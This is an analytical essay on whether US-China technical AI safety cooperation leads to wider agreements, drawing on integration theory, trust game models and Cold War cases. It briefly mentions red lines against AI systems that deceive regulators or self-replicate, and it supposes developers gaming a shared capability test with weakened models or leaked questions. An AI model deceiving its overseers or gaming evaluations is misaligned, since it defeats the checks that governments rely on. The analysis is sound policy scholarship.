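# Does technical AI safety cooperation between rivals lead to wider governance agreements?

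## What the spillover claim says and how it can be tested

In international relations, spillover occurs when cooperation on one task causes cooperation on another that would not otherwise have happened, or not as soon. The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and distrust each other. Many people who want the two governments to agree on rules for AI propose starting with joint work on narrow technical problems in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. They hope this work will lead to larger agreements. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz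 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Writers usually make the spillover claim in passing, as a point about history. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War project in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways of checking nuclear agreements, "facilitated progress on arms control agreements". This is the spillover hypothesis, that technical cooperation helps to cause the agreements that follow it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also cites Cold War work on nuclear safety as encouraging, and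 adds that such cooperation typically begins with sustained dialogue. But a treaty can follow a technical project for several reasons, and only some of them would justify expecting the same from AI.

### What counts as cooperation, and as agreement

Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent about AI without any joint effort to act on it. In collaboration, the parties pursue shared goals together, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that study the safety of AI models, did in a joint testing exercise that the paper cites.

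The difference matters because most of the ways cooperation might spread depend on contact. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", arguing that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now but that each country can still make progress separately. This is coordination, which requires little of each country and exposes few secrets, but engineers who never meet have few chances to learn whether the other side keeps its word.

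Bucknall and colleagues define "technical" as research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics or similar fields. Technical AI safety cooperation is therefore joint or coordinated research, testing or engineering meant to make AI systems safer or to make rules about them checkable. A dialogue or an incident channel does not meet that definition by itself, though either could lead to work that does. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, favours non-technical subjects such as incident reporting because they are less likely to reveal sensitive technical insights. Many proposals for cooperation between Washington and Beijing are therefore borderline cases, and evidence about scientists sharing a laboratory only partly applies to them.

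A wider governance agreement is an undertaking between governments, extending beyond their joint task, about how they or the companies under them will develop, use or restrict AI. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States, China and others acknowledged the risks of AI, is a weak example. The November 2024 statement, in which the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, is more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stronger treaty, with safety and development commitments from many countries and an executive council to maintain them. Governments give up little by signing a declaration, so anyone who claims that cooperation led to agreement needs to specify which kind.

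### Four routes from one to the other

Some technical work cannot be finished, or put to use, without further agreement. Suppose American and Chinese engineers design a device that reports how much computing a data centre has done. To test it, someone must let foreigners near a data centre. To use it, the governments must agree on which sites to monitor, who sees the readings and which readings count as violations. The need to complete the work creates pressure for a wider deal, whatever the governments think of each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on this route. In its staged plan, verification systems that two countries have piloted develop into the technical and procedural framework for agreements among many countries.

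Proposals most readily mention trust between governments as the route to wider agreements. A government that has seen its rival keep small promises may risk a larger agreement. RAND recommends engaging Chinese specialists now, even in meetings that only restate points of agreement, to build relationships and some trust for later use. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to stay a modest exchange of technical best practices. They think red lines and limits on model releases may eventually be possible, after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

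A 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), complicates this route. Ding compared American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of existing trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. If that holds for AI, rivals need some trust before they can begin the cooperation that is supposed to build it. They can avoid this problem by starting with something simple, but the trust they gain must then be enough for something harder.

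Expert networks could work even between governments that trust each other very little. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts, often from several countries, who share beliefs about what causes what and advise governments accordingly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, are an attempt to build one. They are Track II diplomacy, meaning talks between private experts only, as opposed to Track I talks between officials and Track 1.5 talks that mix the two. Siddiqui and colleagues recount that one meeting produced a statement in Beijing that named red lines for AI, including systems that replicate themselves autonomously and systems that deceive regulators. Agreement among experts is only part of the process, because officials in both capitals would still have to take the advice and do something they would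 not have done otherwise.

Finally, a standing institution makes the next agreement easier to reach, because the meeting room, staff and agenda already exist. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a body to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying incidents and hold consultations after them. Officials who review an accident together might go on to draft a rule to prevent another, but they might not. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless each country has agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

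### Four rival accounts

Better political relations may cause both the technical cooperation and the wider agreement. Two governments that have decided to get along will sign many agreements, and the technical ones may come early simply because they are quick to arrange. The AI items of September 2026 were part of a package with tariff cuts, counter-narcotics work and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first dialogue took place under the existing mechanism for trade talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes of an earlier round that Beijing seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Two governments can therefore hold the same meeting for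 different reasons.

A different doubt is that states cooperate only where it is easy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a document by AI scientists from several regions, points out that certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" while serving a common interest, much as the rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Such advances are a sensible place to begin, but because neither side has much to lose by cooperating on them, success there is poor evidence that states would agree to limit their most powerful models, where both sides have much to lose.

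Cooperation may also be real and durable but stay within its own field. China has been the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers since 2017, Bucknall and colleagues report, while cooperation on AI between the two governments has remained much more limited. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay from China Focus, finds that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as policy cooperation broke down. The title suggests that research can lead to wider cooperation, but the facts are at least as consistent with cooperation that stays within research.

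Cooperation may also do harm. It may leak dangerous knowledge, since, as RAND notes, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could help someone train that ability into a model. A leak could then set off a backlash against every other form of contact. Cooperation may encourage risk-taking, as better brakes encourage faster driving. Regular dialogue can give false reassurance if leaders treat it as proof that the problem is under control and let harder negotiations lapse. On this account, cooperation makes wider agreements less likely, and the evidence would be spill-back, a retreat in which cooperation shrinks in scope or authority.

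### Three levels of outcome

People who argue about spillover often use the word for different results. Suppose American and Chinese scientists jointly test whether AI models can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

Deepening is more cooperation on the same task, such as repeating the test on newer models. Adjacent spillover is a new agreement on a closely related matter that uses the first task's methods, people or institutions. For example, the two governments might require their companies to run that test before releasing a model. Broad spillover is either a general improvement in political relations or agreement on matters with no technical link to the first task, such as naval encounters or tariffs.

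Evidence for one of these levels is not evidence for the next, because different people make the decision and weigh different drawbacks. If the first test went well, the scientists and their agency can probably arrange a repeat among themselves. A legal requirement costs companies money and takes up their time, so ministries and industry have a say. Broad spillover requires leaders to change course on questions on which a pathogen test has little bearing. Deepening and broad spillover may also conflict. IAPS finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see value in taking part. If dialogues last because their scope is narrow, some of the conditions that help cooperation deepen also make broad spillover less likely.

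Several advocates of talks do not claim broad spillover. A May piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a grand bargain leading to broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". A Chinese expert cited in the newsletter AI Safety in China also called a sweeping framework unrealistic, and recommended exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, work on shared terminology and communication about incidents. Proof that technical work never eases a rivalry would therefore not refute these proposals.

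### Telling the accounts apart

Each account leads one to expect different traces.

| Account | Order of events | Decision-makers' records | In a political crisis | Where cooperation was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Technical work precedes the decision to seek agreement | Officials cite its results, methods or people | Work continues, and agreement may still follow | Agreement is rarer or later |
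| Better politics | A thaw precedes both | Officials cite the relationship | Both stop | Agreement follows a thaw just as often |
| Only where it is easy | Cheap items come first, costly ones do not follow | Officials remark on how little is at stake | Cheap work may continue | Costly agreements are equally rare |
| Sealed in its field | Work goes on with no wider result | Officials outside the field ignore it | Work continues, nothing widens | Agreement is no rarer |
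| Harm | Prospects worsen after the work starts | Officials cite leaks, or say the problem is in hand | Opponents use the work against further talks | Agreement is likelier or sooner |

The order of events is the easiest thing to establish, and it can rule spillover out, because technical work cannot have caused a decision made before the work began. It can seldom show that spillover happened, because governments sometimes start technical work when they already intend to sign an agreement. The relevant dates are therefore when governments decided to sign, which are harder to find than the dates of signing ceremonies.

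The best evidence is a document from the time in which an official changes position and gives the technical work as a reason. Memoirs are weaker evidence, since scientists have a motive to remember their own influence, and communiqués are weaker still. For recent cases, such documents are mostly unavailable. Even the ways states manage the risks of working with a rival are opaque, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

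A political crisis is a kind of natural experiment. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues. We would expect this if the talks had depended on the state of the relationship all along. The China Focus essay, however, argues that research cooperation survived a freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not. That survival is evidence against the simplest version of the better-politics account, but it does not establish spillover. Work sealed off from politics also survives, perhaps because no leader cares enough about it to cut it.

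The strongest of the four tests is comparison with cases where cooperation was absent, but advocates attempt it least. RAND makes a start with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union after a history of contact between specialists. A lack of such contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances tended to favour it. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only three countries, and they differed in other ways. RAND reports that American officials held back from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Because the outcome in question was more safety cooperation, the comparison supports at most something close to deepening, and does not show whether any wider agreement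 followed.

An estimate of spillover has to include joint projects that led nowhere and agreements that rivals reached without earlier technical work, as well as the famous successes. Take an invented example with 100 pairs of rival states. Fifty pairs run a joint technical project, and ten of them later sign a wider agreement. Ten of the fifty pairs without a project also sign one. The rate is 20% in both groups, so the projects made no difference. Yet a historian who studied only the ten pairs with both a project and an agreement would find a project before every agreement, and probably a scientist who could explain how the two were connected. If only two of the pairs without a project had signed, the gap would be 16 percentage points, but the pairs that started projects might have been friendlier from the outset. The Joint Verification Experiment is a standard example partly because arms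 control made progress after it. Historians pay less attention to projects that led nowhere and to agreements reached without earlier technical work.

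## Integration theory on how one agreement leads to another

Political scientists adopted the term "spillover" to explain how six Western European countries went from a joint market in coal and steel to a much wider economic union. Their account of how one agreement leads to another is more precise than most proposals for AI talks, and it depends on conditions that the United States and China only partly meet.

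### From Mitrany to Haas

The idea that one agreement can lead to another existed before it had a name. During the Second World War, many writers drew up plans for a more peaceful order. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) studies one of them, the economist David Mitrany. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), Mitrany set out functionalism, the doctrine that international agencies with practical jobs, such as fighting disease, can lay the foundations of peace.

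Haas, Hanreider and colleagues describe the doctrine in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s. In this account, governments separate a technical job from their political quarrels and give it to an agency whose form suits the job. Experts run the agency, and its success becomes a model for others. Agencies with overlapping problems start to work together, and planning bodies then coordinate whole groups of them. The process ends in a general political authority, though Mitrany left this last stage vague. Borders remain, but they matter less because agencies that work across them provide so much of what people need.

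The political scientist Inis Claude doubted nearly every step of this argument. He thought that economic and social questions could not be separated from political ones, and that even if they could, states would insist on settling their political disputes first. He also did not expect people to transfer their loyalty to an institution merely because it existed.

Ernst Haas shared Mitrany's interest in technical work but thought self-interest drove integration. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, the body that ran the joint market, and argued that it could redirect what political actors wanted and expected. His theory, neofunctionalism, holds that integration in one sector creates pressure for integration in others. A steel company, a trade union and a ministry each try to get as much as they can from the joint arrangement, and together they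 expand it, even if none of them feels goodwill toward foreigners or wants a united Europe. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, add that Mitrany looked for changes in popular support, while Haas and his followers looked at elites. Mitrany also believed that an agency's task determined its form and purpose, whereas the neofunctionalists thought its staff and the interest groups around it had their own influence.

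In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas applied the theory outside Europe, to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments. Ruggie et al. (2008), introducing a reissue of the book, write that Haas credited the organisation with a meaningful body of labour law but found that it could not overcome national politics. Its members shared too few ideas and interests, so they settled for neutral technical services, an early example of useful technical cooperation that led to little else.

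Leon Lindberg, the other main theorist, cautiously defined integration in 1963 as a process in which states give up the wish and the ability to run foreign and key domestic policy separately, and instead decide jointly or delegate decisions to new central bodies, while political actors shift their expectations and activities to the new centre. By this standard, two rivals that share a safety test but keep every other decision to themselves have hardly begun to integrate. The mechanisms that Haas and Lindberg described could still operate on a smaller scale, but anyone who applies them to AI has to check that the conditions each one depends on are present.

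### Three mechanisms

Later scholars gave these mechanisms the names functional, political and cultivated spillover.

Functional spillover occurs when governments cannot reach their original goal without acting in a related field. Suppose they abolish tariffs on coal but leave railway rates alone. A national railway can then charge more to carry foreign coal, which has the same effect as a tariff. The governments must either regulate railway rates together or accept that their common market in coal does not work.

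Niemann and Schmitter argue that the pressure has an effect only if decision-makers find it compelling, which is more likely when they care a lot about the original goal and see a strong link between it and the next field. Their example is the free movement of people within the European Union. Officials became convinced that states could not drop checks at their shared borders without common rules on visas and asylum. One could object that those borders had always been porous and that dropping the checks would change less than people assumed. But the officials' belief in the link gave it political force, whether or not it was as strong as they thought.

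The number of possible links between fields also matters. Rivals that cooperate in *n* fields have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which means one link for two fields, six for four and 28 for eight. Functional spillover should therefore be weakest at the start, when advocates of a first narrow project most need it.

In political spillover, interest groups and officials come to think that they can no longer solve an important problem at home, so they take their demands to the new level. Firms that benefit from a common rule form cross-border associations to ask for more. Lindberg focused more on civil servants, who met so often in joint committees that they began to look for solutions together instead of defending fixed national positions. Such habits take time to form, and Niemann and Schmitter find that they develop poorly when an important member of the group is distrusted, when the subject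 becomes politicised or when ministries at home oppose them.

Cultivated spillover occurs when a central body promotes further cooperation, often because its own powers will grow too. In an ordinary negotiation, the least willing government sets the terms or the parties split the difference. A permanent mediator can instead find concessions in related fields for the parties to trade, so that each gains something it values more than what it gives up. Haas called this "upgrading common interests". The resulting package usually covers more than the original dispute, and someone has to administer it, so the central body's mandate expands. The European Commission has done this best when it was united and had the support of interest groups and a powerful member state.

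### Conditions for spillover

Haas thought few tasks were suitable for starting wider integration. Haas and colleagues describe the ideal task as closely tied to economic welfare and specific at the outset, yet impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs are specific, but too trivial for anyone to organise around. Defence is important enough, but joint work on armaments had shown less tendency to spread than common markets. A shared AI test is specific, but it may be too trivial to organise around if it covers only minor risks, and less likely to spread, like work on armaments, if it covers major ones.

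Spillover depends as much on the participating societies as on the task. Haas expected it where elites recruit widely, tolerate dissent and avoid rigid ideology, because such people can join an international body without feeling that they have betrayed anyone. He generally ruled out totalitarian elites, but made an exception for regions where all the governments share one ideological programme, as in communist Eastern Europe. He expected the least spillover among dissimilar states with few shared aims. Whether or not the Chinese system counts as totalitarian, it differs from the American one in the ways Haas had in mind. Independent associations, which drive much of political spillover, can organise freely in the United States but not in China.

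*Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) restates a 1970 theory that turned these background facts into variables, including the relative size and power of the members, the volume of exchange between them, how freely interest groups can organise, how far elites hold compatible values, and dependence on outside powers. Comparable size helps because very unequal partners tend to suspect that one of them is getting most of the benefit. The United States and China do better on this condition than on any other, since neither can dictate to the other. But Schmitter's hypothesis is about change in relative power. He expects members to see the benefits as fair when their relative power changes little, and two states racing to lead in AI watch for such changes.

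Integration also depended on security, which was easy to overlook in Western Europe because the states there already had it. Schmitter points out that another organisation handled the region's external security and that members trusted one another not to use force, so they could worry less about who gained more from a deal. He left coercion between members out of his model, and he saw little room for peaceful manoeuvre in high politics, which covers security, sovereignty and national power. He thought most international organisations would stop growing long before they reached these matters. Washington and Beijing each treat the other as a leading security concern, so a project between them starts close to the point where Schmitter expected growth to end.

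Haas accepted that dissimilar states which normally agree on very little might agree on more if they suddenly recognised a common danger. This is the part of the theory most favourable to AI cooperation. But it is a different mechanism from one agreement leading to another, because the governments would be responding to the danger whether or not their engineers had already shared a test.

### Why the theory predicts failure too

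Early neofunctionalists expected spillover to be more or less automatic. Haas dropped that expectation well before he gave up on the rest of the theory, which he later called obsolete. By the 1960s he described spillover as extremely fragile. When actors discover that a joint project has had unintended consequences, they may learn to welcome them or decide that the project was a mistake. Haas saw little reason to think the second reaction was less likely.

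Schmitter went further and treated stagnation as the normal result. He argues that governments set up a joint body, meet some minimum common aim, and then try to shield the arrangement from disturbance. He calls this encapsulation, and notes that many organisations provide a useful service for decades without taking on new tasks or changing their members. A crisis breaks this pattern, when the arrangement has disappointed someone or caused trouble that its members can no longer ignore. The members then reconsider how many subjects it should cover (its scope) and how much authority it should have (its level).

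The two scales can move separately, so several outcomes are possible. In *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, Stumpf lays out the early version of Schmitter's scheme on these scales. The examples in the table are invented and start from a common AI test that a small joint office runs.

| Outcome | Scope | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Greater | The office also sets binding limits on the release of models |
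| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | Separate talks open on incidents and security, and the office gains nothing |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater | The office, not the governments, now decides what the test contains |
| Retrenchment | Narrower | Greater | The office loses half its subjects but gets more say over the rest |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Smaller | Officials discuss every AI risk and can decide nothing |
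| Spill-back | Narrower | Smaller | Governments cut the test down and take back control of it |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | The office runs the same test every year |

Schmitter later used "muddle-about" more loosely, for governments that keep cooperating without changing their institutions. More importantly, spillover in this scheme requires growth in authority as well as in scope, which is more than people who hope for wider AI agreements usually ask for. Spill-around would satisfy many of them, and Schmitter considered it an attractive and easy strategy because governments can usually find uncontroversial subjects to add. It suits rivals better than full spillover because neither has to submit to a common authority, but it makes no progress on the controversial subjects.

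Schmitter expects governments to leave an arrangement as it is when they are satisfied with their share of the benefits, to extend or strengthen it when they are moderately dissatisfied, and to pull back when they are severely dissatisfied. This differs from the common view that small achievements build up to large ones. A joint test that runs smoothly and pleases everyone may therefore end in encapsulation. A test that almost works, and whose failings both governments badly want to fix, is more likely to lead to further cooperation. This also makes the theory falsifiable. If a joint body takes on a larger role without an earlier rise in tension or frustration, Schmitter accepts that functional pressure did not cause the change.

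### A common test, step by step

Suppose two rival governments agree on a common 40-task test of whether an AI model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Each government runs the test on its own companies' models and tells the other the scores. Both want to keep models with this ability out of criminals' hands.

Governments still have to decide what score should lead to restrictions. If one government restricts models that complete 10 tasks and the other waits until they complete 25, a model that completes 18 will be restricted in one country and on sale in the other, where criminals can use it. The original aim therefore requires common thresholds, which is a pure case of functional spillover. But the pressure to agree on them depends on both governments caring more about that aim than about setting their own limits. A government that joined mainly to learn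 how the other tests its models can accept different thresholds indefinitely.

Once a threshold has consequences, each side has a reason to doubt the other's scores. A company might submit a weakened model or train its model on leaked test questions. The governments therefore need a secure facility where inspectors can confirm which model is running and neither the model nor the questions can get out. This need brings the project into high politics, because the model may be among the country's most valuable assets and its intelligence agencies may use a version of it. The engineering need is as strong as it was for thresholds, but the governments are now much more likely to give up on the aim than to build the facility.

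Governments may also foresee that a first agreement will lead to others. Niemann and Schmitter observe that functional spillover works when governments do not foresee the later steps, or want the first one so much that they accept the risk. In negotiations over the European Union's 1997 Amsterdam treaty, several governments saw advantages in a common policy on trade in services but refused it, partly because they feared it would indirectly let the Commission regulate services at home. A security ministry that expects a shared test to lead to foreign inspections can refuse the test for the same reason. Advocates who promote modest technical talks as the first step towards a treaty make that expectation more likely.

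Reporting comes next, because developers keep changing their models and old test scores soon become outdated. Both governments need to hear about new results and about dangerous events that the test failed to anticipate. The condition they lack may be a willingness to look bad, since the side that reports more honestly will appear to have the more dangerous industry. Governments can also agree on reporting without a test, as Washington and Beijing did when they agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. A reporting agreement that follows a test may therefore not be a result of it.

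Political spillover could help at each of these points. Companies that sell in both countries would rather pass one test than two, so they might lobby for common thresholds and for each government to accept the other's results. After a few years of joint meetings, the testers might defend the shared method inside their own ministries. But the lobbying depends on companies with enough business in both countries to care, and export controls and security rules tend to reduce their number. The officials Lindberg studied had thousands of contacts across many committees. A dozen testers whose own security services distrust them are in a much weaker position, and may learn to avoid sounding too friendly to the other side.

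The governments might still deadlock, with one wanting inspections and the other wanting access to better testing tools. A capable joint office could offer both in one package, together with thresholds and a reporting schedule, which would be cultivated spillover. The office would need permanent staff, the right to make proposals and some independence from the two governments, but rivals tend to set up a contact point with none of these. Having only two members is also an obstacle. The Commission could look for a powerful member state to champion a proposal and help persuade the others, but in a two-member body the only government left to persuade is the champion's rival, which may distrust the proposal because the champion supports it. A third country that both trust might broker the package instead, if it had the technical expertise and something to offer each side.

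A serious cyberattack by an AI model could quickly change these calculations, as Haas's point about common danger suggests. Governments that had refused inspections might accept them within weeks, and they could use the existing test as the standard for those inspections. The attack would be their reason for agreeing, but the test would have affected how soon they agreed and what they agreed on.

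## Models of when small cooperation builds trust

Unlike Haas, advocates of AI talks mostly count on trust growing as rivals keep small promises. Game theorists have found that keeping a small promise builds trust only if a rival with bad intentions would probably have broken it. The safest kinds of technical cooperation rarely meet that condition.

### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard model in a 2000 article and the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return another state's cooperation than exploit it, and defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another is trustworthy.

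Suppose two rival states are considering a pact to limit their most dangerous AI models. Each can cooperate by keeping to the limits or defect by secretly breaking them. The invented numbers below are what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state cooperates | 4 | −5 |
| Trustworthy state defects | 3 | 1 |
| Untrustworthy state cooperates | 3 | −5 |
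| Untrustworthy state defects | 4 | 1 |

An untrustworthy state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, while a trustworthy state does best by matching its rival. Two trustworthy states are therefore in an assurance game, in which both would like to cooperate but either may defect for fear that the other will.

Let *t* stand for trust. A trustworthy state that cooperates can expect 4*t* − 5(1 − *t*), or 9*t* − 5. If it defects, it can expect 3*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 2*t* + 1. Cooperating is better only if *t* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A state that is 80% sure of its rival's good intentions should still refuse the pact, because being exploited is so much worse than having no pact.

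### What a small step reveals

Suppose trust starts at 0.4, and the two governments hold a meeting where experts compare safety tests they have already published. Trustworthy states would join such a meeting with probability 0.9. Untrustworthy states would join with probability 0.8, since it costs them almost nothing. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new level of trust after the rival joins:

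(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

Suppose the rival instead opens its largest data centres to foreign inspectors, which an untrustworthy state would do with a probability of only 0.05. Trust rises to 0.36 / 0.39, or about 0.92, which is enough for the pact. This is a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy state would take but that would harm an untrustworthy one too much for it to imitate. The signal depends on this difference between the two kinds of state, so a lavish summit that either would gladly pay for does not raise trust.

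Repeating the low-stakes meeting adds little trust, because an untrustworthy state that attends the first meeting to look good has the same reason to attend the next 18. The meetings are therefore not independent evidence. If they were, 19 in a row would bring trust above 0.86. If the rival refuses even the low-stakes meeting, trust falls from 0.4 to 0.25, a much bigger change than the gain from its attendance.

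Some first step between holding a low-risk meeting and opening a data centre may be risky enough to be informative but safe enough to take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why Kydd thought that such a step always exists. In Kydd's model, two states play the game twice, and the first round can be worth less than the second. Both kinds of state lose equally from being exploited, but only the untrustworthy kind prefers exploiting a partner to cooperating with it. Trustworthy states are therefore always somewhat more willing than untrustworthy ones to take the risk, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", in Kydd's words.

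With the payoffs above, the first step must be worth between 3*t*/(6 − 5*t*) and 3*t*/(6 − 7*t*) times as much as the main pact. Below that range, an untrustworthy state gains more by behaving well now and cheating later. Above it, a trustworthy state is too afraid to go first. When trust is 0.4, the range runs from 30% to 37.5% of the pact's value. When trust is 0.2, it narrows to about 12% to 13%, and governments that cannot measure these quantities would hit it only by luck.

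Offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions, call this the "Goldilocks problem" and doubt that the right conditions ever occur. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. Players knew their own payoffs and the odds that their randomly assigned partner was trustworthy. Each pair played two rounds for real money, with first-round stakes between one-fifth and two times the second-round stakes.

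The results support Kydd's reasoning but not his optimism. At the lowest first-round stakes, trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, but even then only slightly more than 40% did. When initial trust was low, 60–80% of such pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. Many players were more pessimistic than the odds justified. In one set of games, players earned an average of $0.91 by cooperating in the first round and $0.65 by defecting, yet some trustworthy players still defected. Governments face a harder task because, unlike these students, they aren't told the odds or the payoffs.

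Kydd's model also assumes that a state is equally trustworthy in both rounds. This is plausible for deepening, where the second round is a bigger version of the first, but less so for broad spillover. A government might keep every promise about dangerous pathogens because it fears an epidemic as much as its rival does, and still intend to cheat on limits to military AI. Its good conduct on pathogens would then be weak evidence of how it will act on military AI, where its rival most needs reassurance.

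### Agreement without more trust

Technical work can also make a pact possible without raising trust. If sensors or inspectors catch a violation early, the victim can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. Suppose this verification raises the payoff from being exploited from −5 to 0.5. Cooperating is now worth 4*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*), or 3.5*t* + 0.5, while defecting is still worth 2*t* + 1. The trust threshold drops from 6/7 to 1/3, so two governments whose trust stays at 0.4 can now sign a pact they would have had to refuse before.

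Scientists from rival states have tried to develop reliable sensors together for nuclear arms control. Engineers who succeed at such a project but end up disliking each other may therefore contribute more to a later agreement than a friendly group that produces nothing a government can use.

In most proposals for technical cooperation, the safest work reveals the least about a rival's intentions. Comparing published tests exposes no secrets, so a state with bad intentions will readily take part. The same is true of the research with little competitive edge that the Singapore Consensus recommends. Verification also offers a way around this dilemma, because it protects even a state that has misjudged its rival and so does not depend on evidence of the rival's intentions.

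Building it is hard, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, points out that an adversary would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Allowing this tracking would itself be a costly signal, so the two routes to agreement partly depend on the same politically difficult step.

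### Osgood's graduated concessions

Forty years before Kydd's book, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start without negotiating. He told a 1961 meeting that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image" (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961). If states matched each other's threats, they might match each other's concessions too. Under his plan, called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side makes a conciliatory move and invites a response. If the other side responds, the first makes a bigger move.

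In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to leave the country secure, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), partly address this tension. They require a state to announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and to keep going for a considerable time even if the other side does not reciprocate at once. A long series of steps is harder to fake than a single gesture. Osgood also wanted the steps to range across science, culture, trade, law and arms. Quiet talks confined to AI safety would break two of these rules, since they are neither public nor varied.

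The usual example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced in June that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered production of strategic bombers to stop. Russia Matters recounts that the two governments agreed on a hotline in less than ten days and completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty within a month and a half. They then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material without negotiating the details.

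The speed of these responses suggests that one concession can prompt another, but it is less clear that Osgood's theory explains them. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. The arms control specialist Sarah Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy that someone had sent in, which does not prove that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until years later, and recalled that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous autumn had also given both leaders a strong reason to want calmer relations, whoever moved first.

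The exchange stalled by the autumn of 1963. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it soon afterwards, thought its success had made American officials uneasy. Soviet leaders had begun to offer initiatives of their own, and the officials feared losing control of the process as allies objected and an election year approached. Neither side had yet given up anything that closed off its future options. Bidgood cites a related criticism by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state that has behaved well so far will still do so when higher stakes make cheating more tempting.

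### Trust between leaders

Wheeler's own theory, in *Trusting Enemies* (2018), relies on personal relationships between leaders. He argues that leaders tend to explain away an enemy's peaceful gestures, even those that require large sacrifices, unless they already trust the person making them. Face-to-face meetings can create a bond in which two leaders come to value each other's security and, at the extreme, stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Both leaders must first accept that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear.

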